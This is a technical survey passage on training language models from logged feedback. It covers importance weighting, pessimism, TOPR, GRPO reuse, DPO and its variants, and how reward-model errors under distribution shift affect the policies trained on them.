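This is an ordinary average, so the network can be trained on batches of data. The best S is unknown, so the developer trains a network for each of several values of b and keeps the network with the highest self-normalized estimate.

In a test on CIFAR-10 images, BanditNet trained a network from the log of a policy that was wrong about 49% of the time. The network's error rate fell from 13% to 8.2% as the log grew, and eventually matched that of the same network trained on fully labelled images.

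With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, values of b between about 0 and 0.2 worked well. With b = 1, which corresponds to using IPS on positive losses, the network did worse than π0. In reinforcement learning, b is often set to the learned policy's average reward, which here would be about 0.9, far outside the range that worked well.

### Pessimism and staying near π0

CRM is an example of *pessimism*, which means choosing by a lower confidence bound on value instead of the estimate itself. Suppose every candidate's true value is within c standard errors (SE) of its estimate. If π̂ has the highest lower bound and π* is any other candidate, then

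V(π̂) ≥ bound(π̂) ≥ bound(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2c × SE(π*).

The possible loss compared with π* therefore depends only on how precisely the value of π* can be estimated from the log, even if the estimates for thousands of other candidates are imprecise. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate gives no such protection, because that estimate may have a very large standard error. But pessimism can also lead to rejecting a good policy for lack of data, as happened with always C after 100 ratings.

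In *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, London and Sandler (2018) derive a different penalty. They treat a policy as a random choice among fixed rules, each of which assigns one output to every input. Their bound penalizes the KL divergence between the learned distribution over rules and a prior distribution chosen before seeing the data. π0 can serve as the prior because it existed before the log.

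For policies like POEM's, with normally distributed parameters, the penalty becomes the squared distance between the new policy's average parameters and π0's. This is easier to compute than the variance of the weighted rewards. In experiments, it was competitive with the variance penalty, and better than the usual penalty on large parameters whenever π0 was better than random. It also worked when π0 was estimated from the log. The penalty relies on π0 being a good place to start, but the penalty matters less as the log grows.

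### Early work on translation and semantic parsing

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler applied these methods to text in 2017, starting with machine translation. Translation systems usually show only their top-ranked translation, so the log has no randomness and the propensities don't help. The researchers instead maximized the average of each translation's reward multiplied by its probability under the new policy.

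Like IPS with positive rewards, that objective lets the learner improve its score by making every logged translation more likely, including poor ones. A second version divides by the total probability of the logged translations, much as self-normalization divides by the total weight. Another adds a reward model, as in the doubly robust estimate. Lawrence and Riezler later used human feedback to train a semantic parser, which turns questions into database queries. All of these methods rely on ratings for one input being informative about other inputs.

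### Why disliked outputs cause trouble

Recent methods for language models mostly limit the weights directly instead of penalizing variance. Many build on REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that samples an output from the current policy and adjusts the model's parameters to increase

reward × log π(output).

Training with rewards of +1 and −1 makes liked outputs more likely and disliked ones less likely. If the model generates new outputs for every update, this process corrects itself. Once the model rarely produces a disliked output, training rarely lowers its probability further.

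A fixed log doesn't have this safeguard. The disliked output stays in the log, and every pass lowers its probability again. Reducing the probability from 10% to 1% improves the objective by log 10, or about 2.3. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% adds another 2.3, although it hardly changes what users see. The gain has no limit, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. The gain from a liked output is limited, because its log-probability can't rise above zero.

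A language model uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so repeatedly making one output less likely can damage others. The log also doesn't determine which outputs become more likely instead, and these may include some that nobody rated.

One way to avoid the problem is to train only on positive rewards. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) does this to teach a model to ask clarifying questions. It uses the inequality w ≥ 1 + log w to replace the importance weight w with a logarithm. For non-negative rewards, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value that can be maximized without propensities. The method is ordinary fine-tuning with each logged conversation weighted by its reward.

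The bound is exact at π0 and gets looser as the policy moves away, so the method favors policies close to π0. In the running example, the optimal policy under the bound gives each output a probability proportional to its probability under π0 times its average reward. That gives 64% A, 28% B and 8% C, with a value of 0.56, up from 0.545 for π0. Further progress would require new outputs from the improved policy. Mukherjee and colleagues also propose a version that subtracts the average reward to reduce noise, but this makes some rewards negative, so the lower bound no longer holds.

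### Tapered off-policy REINFORCE

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOPR, a method that keeps the disliked outputs but reduces their weight as they become unlikely. The table compares TOPR with the alternatives. Here w is the importance weight of the whole text.

| Method | Weight on liked outputs | Weight on disliked outputs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
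| REINFORCE on a fixed log | 1 | 1 | Disliked outputs can ruin the model |
| Fine-tuning on liked outputs | 1 | 0 | Ignores disliked outputs |
| Full importance weighting | w | w | Very noisy |
| Truncated weighting | min(w, 1) | min(w, 1) | Slow to learn good outputs that π rarely produces |
| TOPR | 1 | min(w, 1) | Follows a biased gradient |

If training has made a disliked output 100 times less likely than it was under π0, TOPR gives it a weight of 0.01, so further training barely lowers its probability. Liked outputs keep a weight of 1 even if π rarely produces them. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective has an upper limit, and that any fixed minimum weight on disliked outputs, however small, would remove that limit.

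The main tests of TOPR used Meta's Llama 3 8B and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH. The model generated 16 or 32 solutions per problem, each solution was scored +1 or −1 based on its final answer, and training made one pass through the results. On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions had no readable final answer. TOPR kept improving, and it also beat both training on correct solutions alone and a method based on preference pairs.

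The evidence for TOPR's exact weights is less clear, and TOPR's advantage seems to be reliability more than peak performance. Truncated weighting reached a slightly higher peak accuracy but did worse when correct solutions made up a small share of the data. Full importance weighting matched TOPR under the default settings, which limited the size of each update. With that limit relaxed and 60% incorrect solutions in the data, full weighting made the model worse than before training, while TOPR still improved it.

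Accuracy was highest when correct solutions carried about 10–20% of the total weight. A developer can adjust this share by subtracting a constant from the rewards. If half the solutions are correct, subtracting 0.8 from rewards of 1 and −1 leaves 0.2 and −1.8, so correct solutions carry 10% of the weight. In BanditNet's experiments, however, the best constants gave correct answers most of the weight. The best constant therefore depends on the method and data, but in neither case was it the average reward.

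Le Roux and colleagues then repeated the cycle of generating solutions and training on them. For each problem they sampled 64 solutions, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the training set with incorrect ones. This raised accuracy on GSM8K to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when solutions were selected at random. They also used TOPR to train a model to check solutions to MATH problems. The model's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, partly because almost none of its verdicts were unreadable after training.

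In these experiments, the logging policy was nearly always the model being trained, as it was at the start of the round. The researchers expect numerical difficulties with logs from a different model. Answer correctness is also a cleaner signal than thumbs-up ratings, so the results don't show how well TOPR would learn from an old log of user feedback.

### Reusing outputs for many updates

Developers often train on each batch of outputs several times because generating text is slow. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. It weights each token separately and ignores a token once its weight has moved too far in the direction the update favours, typically above 1.2 for above-average answers or below 0.8 for below-average ones.

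Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, increased the number of updates per batch of outputs from the usual 4 to 1,024. With the standard limits, GRPO left many tokens out of its updates and stopped improving early. With much looser limits, from 0 to 5, it learned quickly and then collapsed.

The researchers traced the collapse to below-average answers containing a token that had become at least 10,000 times less likely than when the model generated it. Ignoring only those tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but ignoring the tokens after them did. Because per-token weights don't include the probability of the earlier text, training kept changing how the model would continue passages it would almost never write.

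μ-GRPO keeps the loose limits but drops the whole answer if it is below average and contains such a token. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
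| DeepSeek 7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models and trained about 1.5 times as fast on average. Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic and wouldn't reveal a later decline.

Other experiments also show that limits on the weights matter, but they differ on how much reuse hurts performance. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model trained on each batch for 32 updates. With clipped weights it scored about 53%, as well as with fresh outputs. It lost 3.5 to 6.3 points when the researchers ignored the mismatch or used unclipped weights, and in one of the two runs unclipped weights did worse than ignoring the mismatch. But in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm as updates per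 batch rose from 4 to 16.

Weighting whole answers can also limit how much a model learns from good ones. *ReSPO* (2026) finds that long answers tend to get low weights, so a long correct answer may contribute little to training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training a model for multi-step tasks, likewise criticizes truncation that treats good and bad outputs alike.

Even with μ-GRPO, generating new outputs during training improved accuracy. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with the total fixed at 4,096 updates. The model reached 45.7% accuracy when all the outputs were generated at the start, and 48.0% when they were generated in four stages, each with the latest version of the model.

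## Training directly on logged preference pairs

Developers can also train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or any new outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO. The DPO loss depends only on the two outputs in each logged pair and doesn't determine the probabilities of any other outputs. The paper left open how well DPO policies generalize beyond the data, compared with policies trained using an explicit reward model.

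### The DPO loss

The derivation starts from a reference policy, usually the model before preference training. Most of the theory assumes that this policy also produced the logged pairs, so π0 stands for both here. The aim is to maximize average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π0. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The best policy is π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.
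2. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z, so every policy implies a reward for each output.
3. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels.
4. If a rater preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π0(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π0(y⁻)])

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The loss falls whenever the preferred output's ratio rises relative to the rejected output's, even if both ratios fall. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, the log compares only two of them, and β = 1.

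| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Unlabelled | DPO loss | KL divergence from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unlabelled output stays at 10% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Unlabelled output rises to 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Unlabelled output rises to 95% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 2.00 |

All three trained policies have the same loss, although one of them produces the preferred output only 4% of the time. That policy would be the right one if the unlabelled output's reward were 5.9 higher than the rejected output's, and the log is consistent with this.

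Similar shifts happen in real training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses on its test set. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that if the rejected output's probability goes to zero, the loss does too, whatever happens to the preferred output. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the preferred output's probability *likelihood displacement*. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good outputs, but it can also move to outputs that mean the opposite of the preferred one. The paper found harmful cases even when the model was trained on a single prompt with one-token answers.

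Moving probability to unlabelled outputs can also be useful. *C2-DPO* (2025) adds constraints that stop both logged outputs from losing probability, but reports that the best results usually came from making some unseen answers more likely. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can work when outputs share features. For example, suppose π0 is equally likely to write summaries with one, two or three key facts, and the policy has a single parameter that controls how strongly it favours including more facts. If raters prefer two facts to one, training might change the probabilities from 33% each to 9%, 24% and 67%. Both logged summaries become less likely, which helps if readers want three facts but hurts if the third makes the summary too long.

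*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that the DPO loss has no term that directly raises the probability of a good response missing from the comparisons. Any increase in that probability has to come from generalization.

### Global and partial coverage

Song and colleagues compare DPO with online reinforcement learning. "Online" here means that the current policy generates new outputs during training and a reward model trained on the old log scores them, without any new human ratings.

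Coverage can be defined at two levels. *Global coverage* requires a constant C such that π(y)/π0(y) ≤ C for every policy π and output y. This requires π0 to give every possible text a probability of at least 1/C, so C would have to be astronomically large for long texts. *Partial coverage* requires such a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of π0.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, even if its implied rewards are accurate on the logged outputs. The proof uses three outputs, only two of which π0 can produce:

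1. The ideal policy divides all its probability between the two supported outputs.
2. Suppose the DPO policy's implied reward is 0.01 too low for both. The comparison between them is unaffected, because the errors cancel.
3. With β = 0.1, both probabilities are exp(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of their ideal values. The other 9.5% must go to the unsupported output.
4. π0 gives that output zero probability, so the KL divergence from π0 is infinite.

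The infinite loss comes from the KL penalty. The users' loss is limited because only 9.5% of outputs change and rewards are bounded. If π0 gave the third output a tiny probability instead of zero, the divergence would be finite. The proof shows that such a policy meets the accuracy condition, but not that training will find it.

Online reinforcement learning avoids this failure if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. After subtracting the KL penalty, the best policy must score at least as well as π0, which has no KL penalty. Its average score can exceed π0's by at most 2R, so its KL divergence from π0 is at most 2R/β, and partial coverage is enough for a performance guarantee. In the three-output example, limiting all scores to the range between the two logged outputs' scores would keep the unlabelled output's probability below 14%.

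Song and colleagues acknowledge that without a limit on scores, the same counterexample would make online training fail too. They consider the limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. But a policy with a moderate KL divergence can still have a few enormous ratios, so partial coverage may also hold only with a very large constant.

A practical remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), applies the DPO loss to the logged pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's own outputs. It needs no ratings of those outputs and no reward model.

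On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, according to GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4% and a divergence of 27, compared with 42.2% and 45 for DPO. In a chat test with Llama 3 8B, HyPO won 30.7% of comparisons after correction for answer length, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, HyPO left the score almost unchanged, at 8.09 compared with 8.10 before training, while DPO lowered it to 7.75.

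HyPO still did worse on summarization than published results for PPO, a standard online reinforcement learning method. Song and colleagues suggest that coverage may be only part of the explanation and that separate reward models may generalize better.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

A different approach is to change the penalty so that it grows faster as the policy moves away from π0. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call their version χPO. Where DPO's loss uses log z, with z = π(y)/π0(y), χPO uses

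φ(z) = z + log z.

It also clips the difference between the two implied rewards to between −2R and 2R, where true rewards run from 0 to R.

The extra z gives different losses to policies that have the same DPO loss. In the three-output example, χPO's loss is 0.11 if the unlabelled output's probability stays at 10%, 0.17 if it rises to 50% and 0.26 if it rises to 95%. DPO's loss is 0.27 in all three cases.

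This formula comes from repeating DPO's derivation with a penalty that adds the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. The chi-squared term limits large ratios, while the KL term keeps every probability above zero, which the rearrangement in step 2 of the derivation requires. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can make an output up to about 22,000 times as likely as under π0, compared with roughly 11 times under the combined penalty.

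The chi-squared penalty also makes the method pessimistic. Let C(π) be the average of π(y)/π0(y) over π's outputs, which equals the mean squared importance weight in the log. If a reward model's root-mean-square error is e on π0's outputs, its average error on π's outputs is at most e√C(π), and

e√C(π) ≤ βC(π)/2 + e²/(2β).

The chi-squared penalty subtracts the first term on the right, apart from a constant. The second term is the same for every policy. Maximizing the penalized score is therefore equivalent to maximizing a lower bound on value, and the possible loss compared with any policy π* depends on C(π*) and not on the coverage of other candidates. Huang and colleagues prove a bound for χPO that is proportional to

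√(C(π*) log(|Π|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

The bound holds for every π*, but it is useful only when π0 covers π* well. In the running four-output example, C is about 10 for π and infinite for π₂, which sometimes produces D, an output π0 never produces. The guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the trained model can represent the best penalized policy. The bound's constant grows exponentially with R. The best β depends on C(π*), which the developer usually doesn't know, and choosing β without knowing C(π*) replaces √C(π*) with C(π*) in the bound.

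The table gives win rates on TL;DR, averaged over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With DPO's usual settings (top row), the difference is smaller than the standard error. But χPO still works with a weak penalty or after repeated passes through the same pairs, where DPO breaks down.

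Explicit pessimism may not always be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves an offline guarantee for a policy that directly optimizes the estimated preferences. That guarantee also depends on how well the logged pairs cover the policies being compared.

### Reweighting the pairs

Developers often train on preference pairs written by other models. DPO gives every pair equal weight, even if the policy would almost never produce either output. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each pair's loss by the current policy's probabilities for both outputs. This is meant to imitate sampling pairs from the current policy and keeping those that already have a label. For long texts, it uses the average log-probability per token and adjusts for the model's usual confidence at each token.

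*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that these weights are correct only if the logging policy was uniform. Otherwise they should use the ratio π/π0 for each output. In the running example, 79% of logged pairs with two different outputs compare A with B. Multiplying by π's probabilities reduces these pairs' share of the total weight to 45%, but their share would be 9% if the pairs were drawn from π. Weighting by the ratios would give the correct share, but with more noise.

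Weighted preference optimization (WPO) nevertheless improved on DPO in both papers' experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, Zhou and colleagues raised the length-corrected win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B. Weighting pairs only by the probability of the rejected output worked about as well as the full method, but weighting them only by the probability of the preferred output usually did worse than DPO.

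Adding the model's own outputs made a much larger difference. With new pairs drawn from five of the model's answers and one by GPT-4 Turbo, ordinary DPO reached 37.9% for Mistral and 44.2% for Llama. But GPT-4 Turbo also labelled these pairs and wrote the benchmark's comparison answers, so the improvement wasn't only due to better coverage. When Zhou and colleagues trained each model only on its own answers, Llama did better than it had with other models' answers, but Mistral did slightly worse, probably because its initial answers were poorer.

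### Doubly robust alignment

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the doubly robust estimate to preferences. Their method, DRPO, estimates how often a rater would prefer π's output to π0's. For a logged pair Y₁ and Y₂, the estimate is

½ Σₐ E_{y∼π}[g(y, Yₐ)] + ½(w₁ − w₂)(Z − g(Y₁, Y₂))

averaged over the log. Here g(y, y′) is the predicted probability that a rater prefers y to y′, w₁ and w₂ are the two outputs' importance weights, and Z is 1 if the rater preferred Y₁ and 0 otherwise. The first part compares new outputs from π with the logged ones, and the second corrects g's errors. Training maximizes this estimate minus a KL penalty.

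Like the original doubly robust estimate, this one needs only one of g and the propensities to be right. The preferences needn't follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the importance weights must be bounded, so the method still needs coverage.

Xu and colleagues tested the estimate on generated film reviews, where the true preference rate was 68.1%. They replaced g with random numbers, calculated the propensities from the wrong model, or did both. When both were wrong, the error stayed large and barely fell beyond 800 pairs, but it became much smaller when either one was correct.

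DRPO clips the weights during training, so correct propensities no longer fully compensate for a bad g. On TL;DR, DRPO beat PPO, DPO and seven DPO variants, with win rates against the variants from 57.5% to 98.5%. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, a version using the Bradley-Terry model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and roughly matched DPO. DRPO's advantage over DPO may not come entirely from double robustness, since DRPO also samples new outputs during training and DPO doesn't.

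### Does coverage explain the advantage of online training?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that online and offline training have the same optimal policies, however poor the coverage. Three of them also worked on Song and colleagues' paper. The main argument, without a reference policy, is short:

1. A policy's log-probabilities assign a reward to every text. Suppose the available reward models are exactly the ones that policies can express in this way.
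2. Fitting a reward model to the pairs is then the same problem as fitting a policy, so both have the same solutions.
3. Reinforcement learning that maximizes the fitted reward plus entropy (a measure of randomness) returns the policy whose log-probabilities define that reward.

A similar result holds for DPO with a reference policy, and both results assume perfect optimization. In the three-output example, the policy that produces the unlabelled output 95% of the time corresponds to a reward model that fits the comparison as well as any other. Sampling that output and scoring it with the same reward model adds no information about whether people like it.

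The two accounts make different assumptions about whether reward models and policies can express the same rewards. Swamy and colleagues assume they can, while Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores but not the rewards implied by a DPO policy. Both theorems can therefore be correct, and the practical question is whether trained reward models and policies behave as if they were equivalent.

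Experiments in a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* suggest that a separate reward model predicts held-out preferences better than a policy of the same size trained from the same starting model on the same comparisons of summaries. At 1.4 billion parameters, the reward model had a likelihood of 0.593 on held-out comparisons, against 0.567 for a policy used as a reward model and 0.526 for a DPO policy.

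The researchers also compared online and offline training with the same DPO loss. For the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries per post and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. The table shows win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 26.2% | 30.5% |
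| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO from the initial model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training did better without any new human ratings. Swamy and colleagues argue that poor control of the KL divergence can't fully explain this, because all the runs used the same penalty. But the online runs applied the penalty to outputs from the policy it was meant to keep them near, while the offline pairs came from a mixture of other policies. This difference, which Song and colleagues consider important, weakens the argument. HyPO's remaining gap to PPO is better evidence that the penalty isn't the whole explanation.

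Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is often simpler than writing one. Training can then find a simple, accurate reward model from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple reward models, while offline training searches all policies. Consistent with this, much smaller reward models were about as good as large ones at choosing the best of several summaries.

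Online training may improve on offline DPO because judging an output is easier than writing one. One test of this explanation used tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, online training after offline DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. But there are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so better coverage could also explain the smaller gain.

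A test with full-length summaries distinguishes between the explanations better. The researchers sampled pairs from the policy and labelled them by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a hidden reference summary. Online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352. When GPT-4o instead labelled pairs sampled from the initial model, online training after offline DPO raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. Coverage was probably similar in the two tests, so the type of reward seems to matter. However, a reward model has no access to the hidden reference summary, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help.

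Labelling new pairs in each round would add information that none of these online runs had. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a well-designed first batch can produce a policy that covers the best policy well enough to make the next round's comparisons informative. However, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online preference training is still limited to what the learner produces.

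## Training a reward model and using it on outputs unlike its training data

Online training generates new outputs, but the reward model that scores them has usually been trained only on comparisons of π0's outputs. As the policy moves away from π0, the reward model scores text that is less and less like its training data. How much this matters depends on whether the log covers the new policy's outputs and whether the reward model can represent the true reward.

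### When selection does no harm

*Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) defines *covariate shift* as a shift in which the input distribution differs between training and use but the relation between input and label stays the same. Reward models face this kind of shift because π produces different outputs than π0 does, but a rater should judge a particular output the same way whichever policy produced it.

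Covariate shift doesn't bias a reward model that can express the true reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this for choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The expected loss on any pair is a fixed amount, due to the randomness of raters' choices, plus the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. The true reward makes that divergence zero for every pair, so it minimizes the total expected loss no matter how often each pair is sampled.

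If the log leaves gaps, as it does for D in the running example, other rewards can fit the logged data as well as the true one. With unlimited data, selection is therefore harmless if the model can express the true reward and the logged pairs determine every score that matters.

### Fitting a line to a curve

Under misspecification, no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true reward, and the best fit depends on where the data come from. For example, suppose an answer's reward depends only on its length, x, in hundreds of words:

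r(x) = x − x²/4

The reward for an answer of x hundred words is x − x²/4, which rises from 0 for an empty answer to 1 at 200 words, then falls back to 0 at 400. The old policy, π0, writes fewer than 200 words 90% of the time and 200 to 400 words 10% of the time, with all lengths in each range equally likely. The new policy, π, always writes 200 to 400 words, again with all lengths equally likely. With unlimited ratings of π0's answers, a straight-line reward model fitted by least squares is 0.44 + 0.19x. The best line for π's answers is 2.17 − 0.5x.

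| Words | True reward | Best line for π0's answers | Best line for π's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.67 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 0 | 1.21 | 0.17 |

The first line gives longer answers higher scores at every length, because most of the ratings come from the range where longer is better. A policy trained on it would write 400 words and receive no reward. More ratings wouldn't help, since the log is already unlimited and a tenth of it is long answers. Adding an x² term would let the model fit the curve exactly using either policy's answers.

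Importance weighting turns the first line into the second. π writes each long answer ten times as often as π0 does and never writes a short one, so long answers get a weight of 10 and short answers get a weight of 0. If π0 had never written more than 200 words, no weights could turn the first line into the second.

The second line is accurate only near π. It predicts 1.67 for a 100-word answer worth 0.75, so a policy trained on it for long would end up writing answers shorter than the best length. The developer would have to refit the line as the policy changed. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which deals with advertising systems, instead weights one reward model towards an equal mixture of all the candidate policies, so that it can score them all. A straight line fitted this way would be a compromise between the candidates.

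When data are limited, raising the weights to a power below 1 can stabilize the fit. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on unknowns such as the size of the shift, the noise and the degree of misspecification. Analysts usually choose it with a statistical selection criterion or weighted cross-validation.

It's less clear how badly misspecified a large neural network is. It can represent far more than a straight line, but the Bradley-Terry model may not accurately describe how people choose.

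### How a well-fitted reward model can produce a bad policy

Poor coverage in the training data can ruin a policy even when the reward model is correctly specified. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, each of four outputs has two features, and the true reward is −1 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second.

| Output | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
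| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The log contains many comparisons of outputs 1 and 2, but only one of outputs 2 and 3. Output 2 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the fitted model gives the first feature a positive value, and the policy picks output 1 or 2 instead of output 4, for a loss of at least 1.0. More comparisons of outputs 1 and 2 can't correct the mistake because they measure only the second feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays above 0.1 however large the log is.

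Their alternative is a pessimistic version of the same fit:

1. Fit the reward model as usual.
2. Find all the parameter values that are plausible given the comparisons. The range is wide for features that few comparisons measure.
3. Score each policy by the lowest value that any of these parameters gives it, relative to a reference output.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

For a linear reward, the score in step 3 is

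θ̂ · (φ − v) − c ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ − v)‖

θ̂ is the vector of fitted parameters, φ is the average feature vector of the policy's outputs, and v is the reference output's feature vector. Σ summarizes the feature differences in the logged pairs, λ is a small constant, and c sets the width of the plausible range and shrinks as more pairs are logged.

Suppose output 3 is the reference. Output 4 differs from it only in the second feature, which is measured precisely in the log, so its penalty shrinks towards zero. Outputs 1 and 2 also differ from it in the first feature, which is measured only once, so their penalties stay large. The method eventually chooses output 4, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

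This success depends on the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data, which here would be output 2's. With a large enough log, output 1 would then be the only output known to beat the reference, so the method would choose it and lose 1.0. Pessimism protects against doing much worse than the reference, so it helps little if the reference is bad.

The method doesn't apply directly to neural networks. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual KL penalty as a practical substitute because it keeps the policy near outputs the log covers.

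### Low training error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under distribution shift, a reward model with small training error can lead to a policy with large regret, according to the summary in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose π0 writes one bad output once in 10,000 answers. The reward model scores it 1 although it's worth 0, and correctly scores everything else 0.5. The mean squared error over π0's outputs is only 0.0001, but a policy that maximizes predicted reward will write only the bad output.

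A KL penalty reduces this problem. By the formula in DPO's derivation, the bad output makes up about 1.5% of answers from the policy that maximizes the penalized reward when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, and 69% when β is 0.05.

In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyze this amplification for a simple two-layer network. Lowering β lets the policy optimize reward more strongly but makes the reward model's mistakes more harmful. One remedy is to give high-reward examples more weight when fitting the reward model, since the new policy will produce them more often. In practice those weights have to come from an earlier, imperfect reward model, and its errors limit how low β can safely be set.

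Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the reward model's error from other sources. A developer measures average predicted reward minus a KL penalty on n prompts, with K outputs each. The penalty uses ℓ, the logarithm of π's probability for an output divided by π0's, clipped to between −τ and τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measurement differs from the true objective by at most the sum of three terms:

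- **Sampling error:** (1 + 2βτ) × (√(log(4/δ)/2n) + √(log(4/δ)/2nK))
- **Reward-shift error:** √(1 + χ²) × √L
- **Clipping error:** β times the average amount that clipping removes from ℓ

The reward-shift term is the same bound that motivates χPO's penalty. L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, and the mean squared weight, 1 + χ², now includes any change in prompts. Evaluating more prompts and outputs reduces only the sampling error. A lower τ also reduces sampling error but increases clipping error. For 1,000 prompts with four outputs each and δ = 0.05, the rule Tang and colleagues derive would clip the most extreme 14% of the log-ratios.

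In the running example, the reward-shift term closely matches the reward model's average error on π's outputs. The earlier reward model underrates C by 0.3 and is right about A and B, so its root-mean-square error on π0's outputs is 0.067. The square root of the mean squared weight for π is 3.16. The product of these two numbers is 0.21, the same as the model's average error on π's outputs.

The term is far less informative for long texts. In the earlier 200-token example, the mean squared weight was about 2,550, so the multiplier is about 50. A root-mean-square error of 0.02 would then allow an average error of 1, the full range of the reward, though the actual error may be much smaller. L is also hard to measure because it compares predictions with true rewards, which preference labels don't reveal.

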